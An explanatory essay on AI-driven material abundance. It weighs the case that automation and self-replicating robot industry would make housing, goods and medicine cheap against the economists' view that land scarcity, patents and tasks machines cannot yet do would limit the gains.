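# Would AI-driven abundance bring cheap housing, cheap goods and medical advances, and what would still limit it?

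## What abundance means, and how costs turn into prices

Material abundance is a state in which most goods and services cost very little to produce relative to people's incomes. Some AI developers and economists expect AI and robots to bring it about by taking over most of today's paid work. Others expect slower or less even progress, either because a few steps in production that are hard to improve would hold back the rest, or because some of the things people want most would stay scarce however good the machines became.

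If machines did most work, would a flat in San Francisco, a refrigerator and a cancer drug all become cheap? All three take human labour, but at different stages. A refrigerator is largely parts, assembly and shipping, and many firms make nearly identical ones. A drug in tablet form usually costs little to manufacture, but the research and trials that come first cost a great deal. The flat needs land in San Francisco as well as builders.

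### Cost, price and affordability

The cost of production is the total of wages, materials, machinery, and the return investors require to fund it. The price is what the buyer pays, and affordability is that price relative to the buyer's income. The three often move together, but they don't have to.

In San Francisco in 2026, home prices rose without a matching rise in costs. According to NPR's *AI wealth is creating a 'mansion shortage'* (2026), the median home there sold for 25% more than a year before, and a three-bedroom condo with an asking price of $2 million counted as entry level for a family. The cost of building a thirty-year-old flat did not change in that year, but the number of well-paid buyers grew as AI companies expanded in a city already short of homes.

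Whether a rent is affordable depends on the renter's income. A couple who spoke to NPR rented a two-bedroom flat for $5,200 a month. *Labor Productivity in Construction* (Potter, 2025) notes that the median American renter spends 31% of their income on housing. At that share, a household would need to earn about $201,000 a year to rent the flat. Estate agents in the city described newcomers in their twenties who could easily pay $10,000 a month, but most Americans could not afford even $5,200.

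Low prices do little for people without income, because someone with nothing to spend can't buy even a $50 refrigerator. How cheap things would become is a separate question from whether people would still get income from wages, shares or the state once machines did most of the work.

Comparing prices across years requires a real price, which is either adjusted for general inflation or counted in the hours of work needed to pay it. If a refrigerator sold for $800 some years ago and sells for $1,000 now, while prices in general rose by half, the new one costs $667 in the earlier year's dollars, so its real price has fallen by 17%. A buyer who earned $20 an hour then worked 40 hours for the old refrigerator, while a buyer who earns $32 an hour now works a little over 31 hours for the new one. The hours measure is easier to picture, but it means little for anyone who has lost their job to a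 machine.

Chicago Booth's *Building Costs Aren't to Blame for High Home Prices* summarises research by Brian Potter and the economist Chad Syverson, who tracked American building costs and house prices from 1950 to 2024. Both more than doubled after adjusting for inflation with the GDP deflator. Building costs grew faster than house prices in the early postwar decades, but since 1975 house prices have outgrown building costs by at least 60%. Potter and Syverson do not settle why, though they list limits on new supply in high-demand areas as one possible cause.

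Marginal cost is the cost of making one more unit. For a refrigerator, that means the compressor, the steel and the shipping. For a pill, it can be a few cents, because the company spent the large sums before selling the first one. For a flat added on top of a half-built tower, it includes concrete, wiring and labour but no extra land, provided the city allows the extra floor.

### What keeps a price above cost

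Competition pushes prices down toward cost. If refrigerators cost $500 to make and sell for $900, a rival can offer one at $800 and still make a good profit, and another can offer one at $700. This continues until the price covers only the cost plus an ordinary return. If better machines then cut the cost to $300, rivals will start undercutting each other again.

Builders of new American homes seem to face something like this. *Cost of Constructing a Home in 2024* (2025), a member survey by their trade association, the National Association of Home Builders (NAHB), puts the average builder's profit at 11.0% of the sale price, up from 10.1% two years earlier. That margin is respectable but far too small to explain the price of a $2 million condo.

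Three things can stop the undercutting before price reaches cost: a cap on quantity, a patent or other monopoly, and scarce land.

Suppose a city caps new flats at 100 a year, and the hundredth-highest bidder will pay $900,000. The flats will sell for about $900,000 each. If robots then cut the building cost from $500,000 to $300,000 per flat, the price won't fall, because supply and demand haven't changed. Developers will bid more for plots with building permission, and the $200,000 saving will go to the owners of those plots.

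A patent gives one company the sole right to sell an invention for a number of years, so the company can choose whichever price earns the most. In the simplest textbook case, the number of buyers falls in a straight line as the price rises and reaches zero at some price A. If the marginal cost is c, profit at price p is proportional to (p − c)(A − p), which is largest at p = (A + c)/2, halfway between c and A. If A is $10,000 for a month of treatment and c is $100, the most profitable price is $5,050. If automation cut c to zero, the most profitable price would be $5,000, about 1% lower. Real drug prices also depend on bargaining with insurers and governments, so these figures are only a sketch. When the patent runs out, other firms can copy the drug, and the price starts to fall towards the cost of making it.

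Land rent is what a location earns because it is scarce, apart from anything built on it. For example, two identical coffee kiosks might buy the same beans and pay the same wages, but one is at the entrance to a railway station and the other is two streets away. If the station kiosk makes $200 a day more before rent, its landlord can charge up to $200 a day more before the tenant would do better to move. That extra $200 is land rent. If both kiosks get a machine that saves $50 a day, the gap between them is still $200.

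The price of a home includes land rent, but this doesn't explain the whole price gap between expensive and cheap cities, because construction costs differ too. Potter cites a 2023 survey in which a townhouse in San Francisco or New York cost nearly twice as much to build as a single-family house in Houston or Dallas. After the costs of building and selling, the rest of a home's price is mostly the value of the location and of permission to build there. These two are hard to separate in practice. A plot where the city allows forty flats sells for far more than an identical plot where it allows one house, so a legal cap can look just like a natural shortage of land. The difference matters because a council can lift a cap but can't create more land near offices.

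### How much a free input takes off the bill

How far cost itself would fall is partly a matter of arithmetic. The simplest calculation assumes fixed proportions, meaning that each unit of output needs a set amount of each input, as in a recipe. An input's cost share, s, is the fraction of the unit's total cost spent on that input. If the input becomes free, spending on the other inputs stays the same, so the total cost falls by only the fraction s. If the input's price falls by a fraction d, the total cost falls by s × d. When flour is 15% of the cost of a loaf, free flour makes the loaf 15% cheaper to make, and halving the price of flour makes it 7.5% cheaper.

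NAHB put construction at 64.4% of the average sale price of a new American home in 2024, the highest share since its series began in 1998. The finished lot took 13.7%, and builder profit, overhead, commissions, financing and marketing made up the rest. Potter estimates that about half of construction cost is labour and the other half is materials and components. If labour on the building site became free, a new home would cost about 32.5% less (0.65 × 0.5, with construction rounded to 65%).

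The average new home sells for about $499,000, according to NAHB's *Home Building Regulatory Cost Burdens Increased 40% from 2021 to 2026* (2026), which attributes $131,734 of that, or 26.4%, to regulation. NAHB is a builders' lobby, so it has an interest in a high figure for regulation, but less reason to misstate the price. If free building labour alone took 32.5% off the price and the buyer got the whole saving, the home would sell for about $337,000, which is around $162,000 less but still expensive. The blogger Austin Vernon does the same calculation in *Rapid Construction Techniques* for robots that are cheap rather than free. Vernon assumes that construction is 60% of the cost, that labour is half of that, and that wages fall by 80%, which gives a saving of about 25%.

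Removing one cost also makes the others a larger share of the total. Without the labour cost, the lot goes from 13.7% of the price to about 20% of the smaller total, even though its cost hasn't changed. Any further saving has to come from the remaining costs.

Some of the remaining cost is also labour, because the price of materials includes wages. Potter gives steel as an example. Before the Bessemer process, producing the charcoal for a ton of steel, roughly the amount in one car, took on the order of 1,000 days of work, so a buyer of that steel was mostly paying for labour. Suppose, for illustration, that 40% of what a builder pays for materials today goes on wages at sawmills, cement works and trucking firms. Free labour there would take off another 0.325 × 0.4 = 13% of the cost of the home, for a total of 45.5%. The sawmill's suppliers, such as the logging crew and the power station,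 have wage bills too, and each step back along the supply chain adds a smaller saving. In the extreme case where the cost of materials turned out to be entirely wages, the whole construction bill, 65% of the cost of the home, would go. Parts of the remaining 35% are wages as well, such as the agent's commission and the pay of the crews who lay pipes and roads to the lot.

It is uncertain how much of this longer fall would happen. Potter points out that lumber, drywall and concrete already come from efficient high-volume factories and are about as cheap per pound as anything people make, and he sees no obvious large savings there. His judgement concerns ordinary improvements to the factories, though, and an economy in which mining, freight and power also ran without paid labour would be very different from the one he describes. Vernon thinks trucking and materials could get cheaper if robots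 spread throughout the economy, and that land might get more expensive.

Fixed proportions are a simplification too. If labour were free, a builder might cut and fit rough timber on site instead of buying ready-made parts. The cost would then fall by somewhat more than the rule's 32.5%, because the builder would switch only if the new method cost less than the old one. The general formula also depends on how easily one input can replace another, and economists who expect slow gains rely heavily on this factor.

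How much cheaper construction lowers home prices also depends on location. Construction is 60–70% of the cost of bringing a home to market where land is readily available, according to Chicago Booth, and a smaller share where it isn't. If construction makes up half the price of a flat in a costly city, and labour is half of that, free labour would cut the price by at most a quarter. Buyers might not get even that saving if the number of homes is capped.

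### Who would do the work

Free labour on this scale would require artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do every task a person can do, with robots for the physical ones. Software is much further along than robots. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the AI developer's newest models, released in November 2026, had designed three working electronic devices from scratch and solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard* (Newman, 2026) notes that robotics has no equivalent of ChatGPT that ordinary people can try. When the startup Physical Intelligence tested its robot on simple household jobs such as peeling an orange, it succeeded 52% of the time and was mostly four to ten times slower than a person, according to the newsletter Understanding AI (2026). Newer robot models can learn some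 tasks from a single demonstration, so the gap may narrow quickly.

For housing, the gap determines which costs AI can affect. An AI that could do every office task but no physical work could reduce overhead, sales commissions and marketing, which make up 9.3% of the price of a new home in NAHB's breakdown, along with any design work and paperwork included in the construction figure. Reducing the 32.5% would require machines that can frame walls and hang drywall.

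## The case that AI would make nearly everything cheap

If labour on the building site were free, the price of a new American home would fall by about a third. Some AI developers expect prices to fall much further. They think machines would take over the work of producing every input and then build more machines, until almost anything cost little more than the energy and minerals that went into it.

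The best-known version of the argument is *Moore's Law for Everything*, an essay Sam Altman (2021) published twenty months before his company, OpenAI, released ChatGPT. For decades, computer chips became twice as powerful at the same price about every two years, a pattern known as Moore's law. Altman asked readers to imagine the cost of housing, education, food and clothing also halving every two years for decades. He thought technology could make this happen, though he gave no starting date.

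Prices that halve every two years fall by about 29% a year. After ten years they have halved five times, to about 3% of their original level, and after twenty years they are just under 0.1% of it. A $1,000 refrigerator would cost $31 after ten years and 98 cents after twenty. The average new American home, now about $499,000, would cost $15,600 and then $487.

Altman argued that AI would lower prices because labour is the main cost at many stages of supply. He described robots building a house on land the owner already has, using solar power and materials they mine and refine on site. Building the house would cost about as much as renting the robots, which would be cheap if other robots had built them.

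The owner of that house doesn't have to buy the land, but most buyers do. The lot under the average new home costs about $68,000, or 13.7% of the price. If the lot kept its price while everything else halved every two years, the home would cost about $82,000 after ten years and could never fall below $68,000. Altman assumed that American land would roughly double in value in a decade, since it is one of the few assets with a fixed supply. On that assumption, the home would cost about $150,000 after ten years, a fall of 70%, compared with 97% if the price of the land also halved every two years.

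He also expected owners of companies and land to gain at the expense of workers. To address this, he proposed a yearly tax of 2.5% on the value of large companies and privately held land, with the proceeds paid to all adults. He estimated that each adult would receive about $13,500 a year within a decade, which would buy more than it does now if prices had fallen.

### Radical abundance

"Radical abundance", the AI industry's favourite name for this future, is older than the current industry. K. Eric Drexler (2013) used it in *Radical Abundance* for what he expected from atomically precise manufacturing, in which machines build products by putting each atom exactly where the design calls for it. Solar panels made this way would cost no more than cardboard and aluminium foil. According to a review in The Space Review, *The coming era of atomically precise manufacturing and its implications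 for space*, they could also use common elements such as carbon and oxygen instead of rarer ones such as copper. The closest thing anyone had built by 2013 was a prototype circuit board.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and won a Nobel Prize for AI that predicts protein shapes, uses the phrase more broadly. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Google's Nobel-winning AI leader sees a 'renaissance' ahead* that Hassabis forecast a "golden era of discovery" in ten to fifteen years, with personalised medicine and new materials for fusion or solar power. He expects abundance to come mainly from AI doing science faster, whereas Drexler expected it to come from a new way of making things. Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, also puts biology and health first among the benefits he expects.

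Elon Musk has made the largest claims. Fortune (2025) reported his guess that money will stop being relevant if AI and robots keep improving, an idea he took from the science fiction of Iain M. Banks. In April 2026, according to Barchart, he wrote that everyone could have a penthouse if they wanted, and that output of goods and services would be "several orders of magnitude higher" than today's. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so he seems to mean at least a thousand times as much.

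Musk did not explain how he arrived at that number. His company Tesla is developing a humanoid robot, Optimus, and Altman needs investors to pay for data centres, so both men gain if people believe them. A few researchers without a similar financial stake have tried to work through how AI would make things cheap.

### Cheap thinking, then cheap physical work

AI itself would become cheap before other things do. On his blog, Altman (2025) estimated that the price of a given level of AI ability falls about tenfold every year. Once robots build the data centres, he expects the cost of AI to settle near the cost of the electricity it uses. He said the average ChatGPT question uses 0.34 watt-hours, so at 15 cents a kilowatt-hour, a dollar would buy the electricity for about 20,000 questions.

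Cheap cognitive work by AI could raise physical output before robots work well. Davidson and Hadshar (2025) imagine AI watching manual workers through phone cameras and advising them in real time in *The Industrial Explosion*, a research note for the think tank Forethought. They guess that this could double the output of the average worker, that better management could triple the output of the average firm, and that office workers who had lost their jobs could double the manual workforce. Multiplied together, these gains would raise output twelvefold, which they round down to about tenfold.

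Davidson and Hadshar base their figures for workers and firms on how far the best are ahead of the average today, and they assume that AI could close most of that gap. Ten times the output would also take a lot more steel, timber and machine time, which good advice can't supply.

Robots would come next. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Damon Binder (2026) argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate machinery. People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, so he thinks hardware is not what holds robots back. Industrial arms with no human operator could not see or think, so engineers had to program every movement in advance.

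Binder prices a humanoid robot at $30,000, compared with the $20,000 that Tesla reportedly wants for Optimus. If it works around the clock in place of a person who costs $30 an hour, it pays for itself in 1,000 hours, or six weeks. If it lasts three years, it costs a little over $1 an hour, before electricity and repairs. Vernon puts the labour in a modern house at 1,500 to 5,000 hours, which would cost $1,700 to $5,700 in robot time. That is roughly the calculation behind Altman's robot-built house.

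All of this assumes a robot that works as fast as a person. The Physical Intelligence robot that peeled oranges was mostly four to ten times slower than a person. At a tenth of human speed, Binder's robot would take 60 weeks to pay for itself, which would still make it a good investment. Reliability matters more, because a robot that fails at half its jobs needs a person standing next to it.

### Robots that build robots

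So far this only makes labour cheap. The larger claim is that robots would build more robots and the factories to make them in, without a shortage of workers slowing production. Davidson and Hadshar call this an industrial explosion. They mean that a network of mines, factories and machines could together produce everything in the network, not that a single robot could copy itself.

Today's economy can't grow this way, because every new factory needs workers, who can't be manufactured. Binder points out that people consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and that most of the rest goes to replacing worn-out equipment.

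American manufacturers in 2022 had plant and equipment worth about twice the value they added that year. From this, Davidson and Hadshar conclude that a network of factories making only more factories could double in size in about two years. They think better management by AI would cut that to a year or less.

They also try a second method, starting from a $100,000 humanoid robot that works three shifts at twice the average worker's pace. At a labourer's wage, its work is worth $240,000 a year, enough to buy another robot in five months. Building new factories quickly costs far more than using existing ones, but design work would be cheaper. After adjusting for both, they again arrive at about a year. They trust this method less than the first.

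Binder gets a similar answer from more detailed data, the US government's 2017 input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He calculated how fast the economy could grow if it reinvested everything and never ran short of workers. Output would double roughly every year, or in well under two years once he allowed for the time it takes to build things. Robots and chips are such a small part of the total that making them ten times more expensive hardly changes the result.

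The agreement between the two estimates is weaker support than it looks, because both are based on American industrial accounts and on the assumption that machines can already do every job. Binder's estimate is better because it includes power stations and mines as well as factories.

Davidson and Hadshar expect robot production to speed up with practice. Judging from other industries, they think robots would become twice as easy to make after every one to five doublings in their number, and that growth would then be twice as fast. Suppose each such improvement takes three doublings, and the first doubling takes a year. The first three doublings would take three years, the next three eighteen months, and the three after that nine months. After a little over five years, there would be 512 times as many robots.

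If that pattern continued, the number of robots would become infinite by the end of the sixth year, so it must break down at some point. Because fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, Davidson and Hadshar take days or weeks as the fastest doubling time robots could reach. On its most favourable assumptions, their calculation gives a doubling time of less than a second, which is a good reason not to trust it beyond the first few years.

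Their last stage is nanotechnology, where tiny machines build things faster than large ones can, and they cite Drexler's *Radical Abundance* for this. Davidson uses Drexler's term for the stage, atomically precise manufacturing, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a later Forethought podcast with the philosopher Will MacAskill. The one-year estimate does not depend on this stage.

For prices to halve every two years relative to incomes, as in Altman's scenario, output per person would have to double every two years. After ten years, people on average could buy 32 times as much with their incomes. Binder calculates that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months, as would the goods and services people receive. They would receive 64 times as much after ten years, twice what Altman's rate requires. Musk's thousandfold increase would take nearly 17 years.

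However, Binder expects the prices of physical goods to rise at first, because investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers. Total production would take several years to double. Bringing the whole world up to the living standard of a wealthy American would require more than ten times today's physical output, which he thinks could be reached within a decade or so of full automation. He also expects services that people want other people to provide, such as babysitting, to become expensive relative to manufactured goods.

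### Energy and materials

Altman (2025) wrote that intelligence and energy would become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s, and that with good governance people could then in theory have anything else. Robots would dig and refine minerals, drive the trucks and run the factories. Optimists use this argument to answer Potter's doubt that building materials could get much cheaper.

Energy is the harder part. In the October 2025 interview *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, on Conversations with Tyler, the economist Tyler Cowen asked Altman what one thing he would want more of to get more computing power. Altman answered "electrons". He expected natural gas to ease the shortage at first, and fusion and solar power to dominate in the long run.

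Binder thinks there are enough raw materials for a far larger economy, except for oil, whose cheap reserves would run out after the economy had grown severalfold. Mining is only about 1% of output, so even large increases in its cost would slow growth only a little. If countries gave up fossil fuels to limit climate change, building solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants at today's costs would lengthen the economy's doubling time to nearly two years.

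The final limit would be sunlight, but it is a long way off. Davidson and Hadshar calculate that 5% of the solar energy reaching the Earth could run about 100 trillion robots, or more than 10,000 per person, if each used as much power as a human body.

### How Altman's view changed

In 2021 Altman wrote that "everything" might halve in price every two years, and housing was first on his list of examples. By February 2025 he was more careful. In his blog post *Three Observations*, he dropped the two-year schedule and wrote that the prices of many goods would eventually fall dramatically, but that the prices of luxury goods and a few limited resources such as land might rise even more dramatically.

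Eight months later Cowen asked Altman how long AI would take to lower rents or home prices, and suggested that land and legal restrictions stood in the way. Altman disagreed about land but conceded that there were many other problems AI would not solve soon. He said home prices might fall a lot through "very strange second-order effects", which he did not specify. But he saw no direct way for AI to lower them soon, and said housing "just looks super hard".

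Altman was more confident about food. He said he would bet on lower prices and would be very disappointed if food were not cheaper within a decade. He also bet, against Cowen, that healthcare spending would fall.

Altman's doubts about housing may have come partly from San Francisco. A few weeks after that conversation, a candidate for the city's Board of Supervisors suggested that OpenAI's charitable foundation could build homes there. Altman replied that affordable housing in the city "takes $1 million a unit", according to The Real Deal (2025), a property news outlet. The outlet put the cost of a typical unit at about $470,000, including land and financing.

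He still expects machines to make most things cheap. In June 2025, between those two statements, he wrote that the first million humanoid robots might go on to run the entire supply chain and build more robots. But he no longer expects this to make housing much cheaper any time soon.

### What would have to be true

For prices to keep falling at anything like Altman's 2021 rate, nearly the whole supply chain has to run without people. Binder considers a case where people still have to do one task in 20. Workers freed from the other 19 could all move to that one, so production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of labour. At Altman's rate, that would take under nine years. For prices to keep halving for twenty years, people could do no more than about one task in a thousand. Binder expects machines to have learned the last tasks by then, but his tables can't test that forecast.

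Energy supply also has to keep up with production. In Binder's model of the build-out, electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in the next two, so it quadruples in about six. Altman's rate requires eight times as many goods by then, so either each product would have to take half as much electricity to make, or prices would have to start falling later.

The last requirement is that producers are free to make more. Binder's tables cover steel and electricity but not planning restrictions. He does discuss regulation, and thinks it could slow an industrial explosion but would be unlikely to stop one, because if one state banned the robots, the factories would be built in a neighboring state. This argument works for refrigerators, since a factory blocked in California can be built in Nevada and its refrigerators trucked to San Francisco. It doesn't work for housing, because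 building flats in Nevada doesn't add to the supply in San Francisco.

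## The case that steps machines cannot do would slow the gains

Many economists doubt that machines will soon take over nearly every task. They argue that the better machines became at other tasks, the more the steps still done by people would limit total output.

American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026) notes that electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet all arrived in that time without speeding up growth. He thinks AI will probably be the most transformative technology people alive today will see, but he expects the change to take something like thirty years, while many AI developers talk about five.

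### Toasters and haircuts

The Baumol effect, named after the economist William Baumol, is the rise in the relative price of things whose productivity grows more slowly than productivity elsewhere. In a simple example, 100 people each work for an hour, half making toasters and half cutting hair. A toaster and a haircut each take an hour of work. Everyone earns $20 an hour and labour is the only cost, so both sell for $20. Then a new production line lets a factory worker make ten toasters an hour, while a barber still does one haircut.

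If the wage stays at $20, a toaster now costs $2 and a haircut still costs $20. A haircut used to cost as much as one toaster and now costs as much as ten. Barbers' pay can't fall to close the gap, because barbers who earned less than the factory wage could take factory jobs. Yet the haircut is no harder to afford. It still takes an hour of work to pay for, while the toaster now takes six minutes.

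How people then divide their spending depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one good can replace another. This is what the 100 hours of work would produce:

| Elasticity | Toasters | Haircuts | Share of spending on haircuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new production line | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| 0 | 91 | 91 | 91% |
| 0.5 | 240 | 76 | 76% |
| 1 | 500 | 50 | 50% |
| 2 | 909 | 9 | 9% |

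At an elasticity of 0, people want one haircut with every toaster whatever the prices. They get 82% more of both, but nine workers in ten are now barbers. Even if toasters became free, the 100 people could have only 100 haircuts and 100 toasters, twice what they started with. At an elasticity of 1 the spending shares stay put, and above 1 people give up haircuts for toasters. (Spending also shifts as people get richer, which is a separate effect.)

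Evidence from computers is consistent with an elasticity below 1. A chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s. But Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, find that the share of American business income that goes to computers fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. The price of computing dropped faster than its use grew. Their figures come from a 2024 release, which misses most of the recent spending on AI data centres.

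### Essential tasks

Jones and Tonetti apply the same reasoning inside production. Making a car or running a shop takes many tasks, and they assume that the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is below 1. Some essential tasks are then weak links, which limit total output however productive the other tasks become. Conversable Economist (2026), a blog by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, repeats his example of the space shuttle Challenger. Brittle rubber seals destroyed it in 1986, and better engines would not have saved it.

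How much would output grow if machines could do some of the tasks without limit? Split the tasks into those the machines take over and the rest. In this kind of model, total output Y satisfies

Y^((σ−1)/σ) = M + R,

where M is the contribution of the tasks the machines take over and R is the contribution of the rest. Each contribution is a weight times the output of those tasks, raised to the same power, (σ−1)/σ. When σ is below 1 that power is negative, so M gets smaller as the machines produce more, and it reaches zero when their output is unlimited.

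In a competitive market, M's part of the sum, M/(M + R), equals the cost share of those tasks, s. Once M has gone, what remains is R, which is (1−s) of the old sum. Raising both sides to the power σ/(σ−1) to get back to Y shows that unlimited machine output multiplies total output by

(1−s)^(σ/(σ−1)).

When σ is one half, the exponent is −1 and the multiplier is 1/(1−s). The same arithmetic applies to journeys. If the flight takes half of a four-hour door-to-door trip, an instant flight cuts the trip to two hours, and no further improvement to the aeroplane can shorten it.

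Tasks that make up 5% of costs would therefore add 5.3% to output if machines did them without limit, and tasks that make up half of costs would double it. The result depends heavily on σ:

| σ | Gain when s is 5% | Gain when s is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.3% | 19% |
| 0.3 | 2.2% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 5.3% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 17% | 700% |

Software is about 2% of the American economy, so with σ at 0.5, unlimited free software would make the country about 2% richer. Jones and Tonetti also consider machines with unlimited productivity doing half of all paid work, a half that is worth a third of the economy. At their preferred σ of 0.3, output rises by less than a fifth. Conversable Economist reports that in the published version of Jones's essay, replacing half of all inputs raises output by 19%, which matches the formula with σ at 0.2.

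These gains are small partly because the formula holds the output of the other tasks fixed, which means the people who used to do the automated work do nothing. If they instead move to the remaining tasks and do them as well as the people already there, the exponent becomes 1/(σ−1), and automating half of all costs at σ = 0.3 raises output by 169% instead of 35%. At σ = 0, the same calculation gives Binder's result that production could grow 20-fold if people still had to do one task in 20.

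Although their forecasts differ, Jones and Binder both think a few human tasks would cap output. Both also allow for workers moving into those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti do in their longer simulations. They disagree about how quickly machines would learn the remaining tasks.

### What automation has done since 1950

To estimate that speed, Jones and Tonetti looked at the past. In their model, either a person or a machine can do each task, and a firm switches to the machine when it becomes cheaper. The two cost the same at that point, so switching adds nothing to productivity at first. The gain comes afterwards, because machines keep improving and people mostly don't. They suggest that today's graduates, without computers, are probably not much better at writing essays or inverting matrices than graduates were in 1950.

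Government accounts record output, wages and equipment, but not which tasks machines had taken over in which year. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research to estimate this. It listed 100 to 150 essential tasks for each industry, all of which people could in principle do, and estimated how far machines had taken over each task in each decade. Averaged over tasks, its estimates put the automated share of work in American private business at 33% in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. By these estimates, machines took over an average of about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

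Jones and Tonetti combine this with the official figures. Output per hour, adjusted for changes in labour's share of income, grew by about 2.3% a year. When machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks, workers concentrate on fewer of them, and at σ = 0.3 this raises adjusted output per hour by 1/(1−0.3), or 1.43%. Automating 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year therefore adds 2.4 percentage points, slightly more than the total growth. That leaves roughly no growth to come from people getting better at their tasks, and it implies that machines improved about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.

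Productivity growth, meaning the growth in output that extra workers and equipment do not explain, averaged 1.2% a year from 1950 to 2023. They estimate that 87% of it would have been lost if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over another task. Machines would have become very good at the third of the work they already did, but the other two-thirds would have slowed overall growth.

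The 87% is much less certain than it looks. It falls to 57% if σ is 0.1 and rises to 134% if σ is 0.5, which would mean that productivity would have shrunk with automation frozen. If machines took over tasks at half the rate ChatGPT estimated, their lead over people would drop from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, leaving the argument with little support. The January 2026 version of the paper estimated that freezing automation would have eliminated essentially all growth, and in it Jones and Tonetti warned that the ChatGPT estimate was the weak point in their results. They plan to repeat the ChatGPT exercise many times to see how much the answers vary.

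### Two simulated futures

For the future, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Higher output pays for more research, which improves machines. The better machines take over more tasks and raise output again. Jones and Tonetti run this loop at two speeds.

In the slower run, machines keep the 3.6-point lead they have had in private business as a whole. Growth starts at 2% a year and reaches only 2.5% by 2075. People in 2060 are 13% richer than if growth had stayed constant. Jones's slides from May 2026 show slightly higher growth, at 2.3%, 2.6% and 3.0% where the March paper has 2.2%, 2.5% and 2.9%.

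In the faster run, machines across the whole economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, where the lead was 9.5 points. Growth starts at 4.2%, twice the historical rate, passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060. A real economy would hit some limit first, as would the robots that double ever faster in Davidson and Hadshar's calculation, but the simulation shows how quickly the weak links would stop holding back growth. This path is even steeper in Jones's May slides.

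The growth explosion happens only if machines eventually learn every task. Jones and Tonetti also try a case in which people must always do 3% of tasks. Growth accelerates for decades and then falls to 0.5% a year, their guess at how fast people improve at such work. In the slower run, for the next 75 years, nobody could tell from the growth figures which case they were in. Work they think may stay human for decades includes rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping an elderly person with dementia through a confused night.

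### How firm the bottlenecks are

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Dominic Coey (2026) thinks this kind of model will not change an AI optimist's mind, because almost nothing in it is specific to AI. Coey was responding to the January version of the paper, in which output was only 4% higher by 2040 than it would otherwise have been. The faster run in the March version partly addresses that complaint, but several of Coey's objections apply to both runs.

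In the model, a single stock of ideas improves machines at every task according to a fixed pattern. In reality, inventors tend to work on what pays most. If rewiring old buildings became one of the last expensive jobs, firms would put enormous effort into robots that could do it. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) makes a related point with a model in which machines learn from the data they gather on the job. In that model, when tasks cannot easily replace one another, capital and data spread across them, and machines take over new tasks fast enough to outweigh the Baumol effect.

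That result comes from a model, though, and the historical record is less encouraging. Firms have always had a reason to automate their most expensive steps, yet on ChatGPT's figures they automated a steady 2% or so of the remaining tasks each year from 1950, and slightly less after 2000. In software, by contrast, the rate has risen substantially. For AI to speed up automation more widely, it would have to make the extra effort more effective, which it may.

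Coey also objects that the model assigns each task to either a person or a machine, when the two often work together. If AI guided an electrician through a difficult rewiring job, the electrician would get faster at a task that no machine could do alone. Davidson and Hadshar guess that such advice could double the output of the average manual worker. Doubling would take about 140 years at the 0.5% a year that Jones and Tonetti assume for human improvement. They chose that figure by introspection, so this objection seriously weakens the slower run, even if the true effect of AI advice is a fraction of the guess.

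Coey also argues that firms could build digital workers by the million, whereas the number of people grows slowly. AI might also improve AI directly, a loop the model can't show because it doesn't distinguish ideas about AI from other ideas. Both would speed up office work and research more than plumbing. They would bring the explosion forward a lot if better AI soon leads to capable robots, but much less if robots lag. Coey concedes that suggesting extensions to the model is far easier than building them.

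Most evidence on σ comes from measuring how easily equipment replaces labour across whole firms or industries. One review of many such studies puts this elasticity at about 0.3, and two recent papers put it at 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these figures as upper limits for σ, because they include the effect of firms handing tasks to machines, which the model counts separately. If that is right, bottlenecks are at least as severe as the estimates suggest. But all the estimates come from conditions in which machines got somewhat cheaper. None covers a world where most work is nearly free and people have strong reasons to find ways around whatever is still expensive.

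Working around a step that machines cannot do usually means redesigning the whole process, which has been slow. Jones pointed out in a talk published by the San Francisco Fed (*Chad Jones*, 2025) that factories had to change their layout before electricity paid off, and that firms had to reorganise before computers did. Rinehart (2026), in testimony to the US Senate's banking committee, dates the end of American factory electrification to the 1940s, some sixty years after Edison's first experiments with electric light. AI could draw up new layouts in an afternoon, which should shorten the design stage. Owners would still have to scrap working equipment and persuade staff, regulators and customers, which took up much of those decades.

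### When the last tasks go

The blog Bayesian Investor (2026) accepts the model but disagrees with its dates. After hearing Jones speak, Bayesian Investor compared his fastest scenario, in which growth reaches 13% by 2040, with a forecast of at least 30%. It argues that the low elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human. The date that matters is when robots can do general physical work as well as a typical person, which it expects around 2030. After that, things like energy would limit growth.

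The industry figures that Jones and Tonetti use end between 2017 and 2023, so they could hardly show a recent break in the trend. Bayesian Investor sees such a break in the rapidly growing length of the software tasks AI can complete, and assumes that physical work will follow. The assumption may be right, but most of the forecast depends on it. For the forecast to hold, the robot that succeeded at 52% of simple household jobs would need to improve a great deal in about four years, and factories would then have to build such robots in large numbers.

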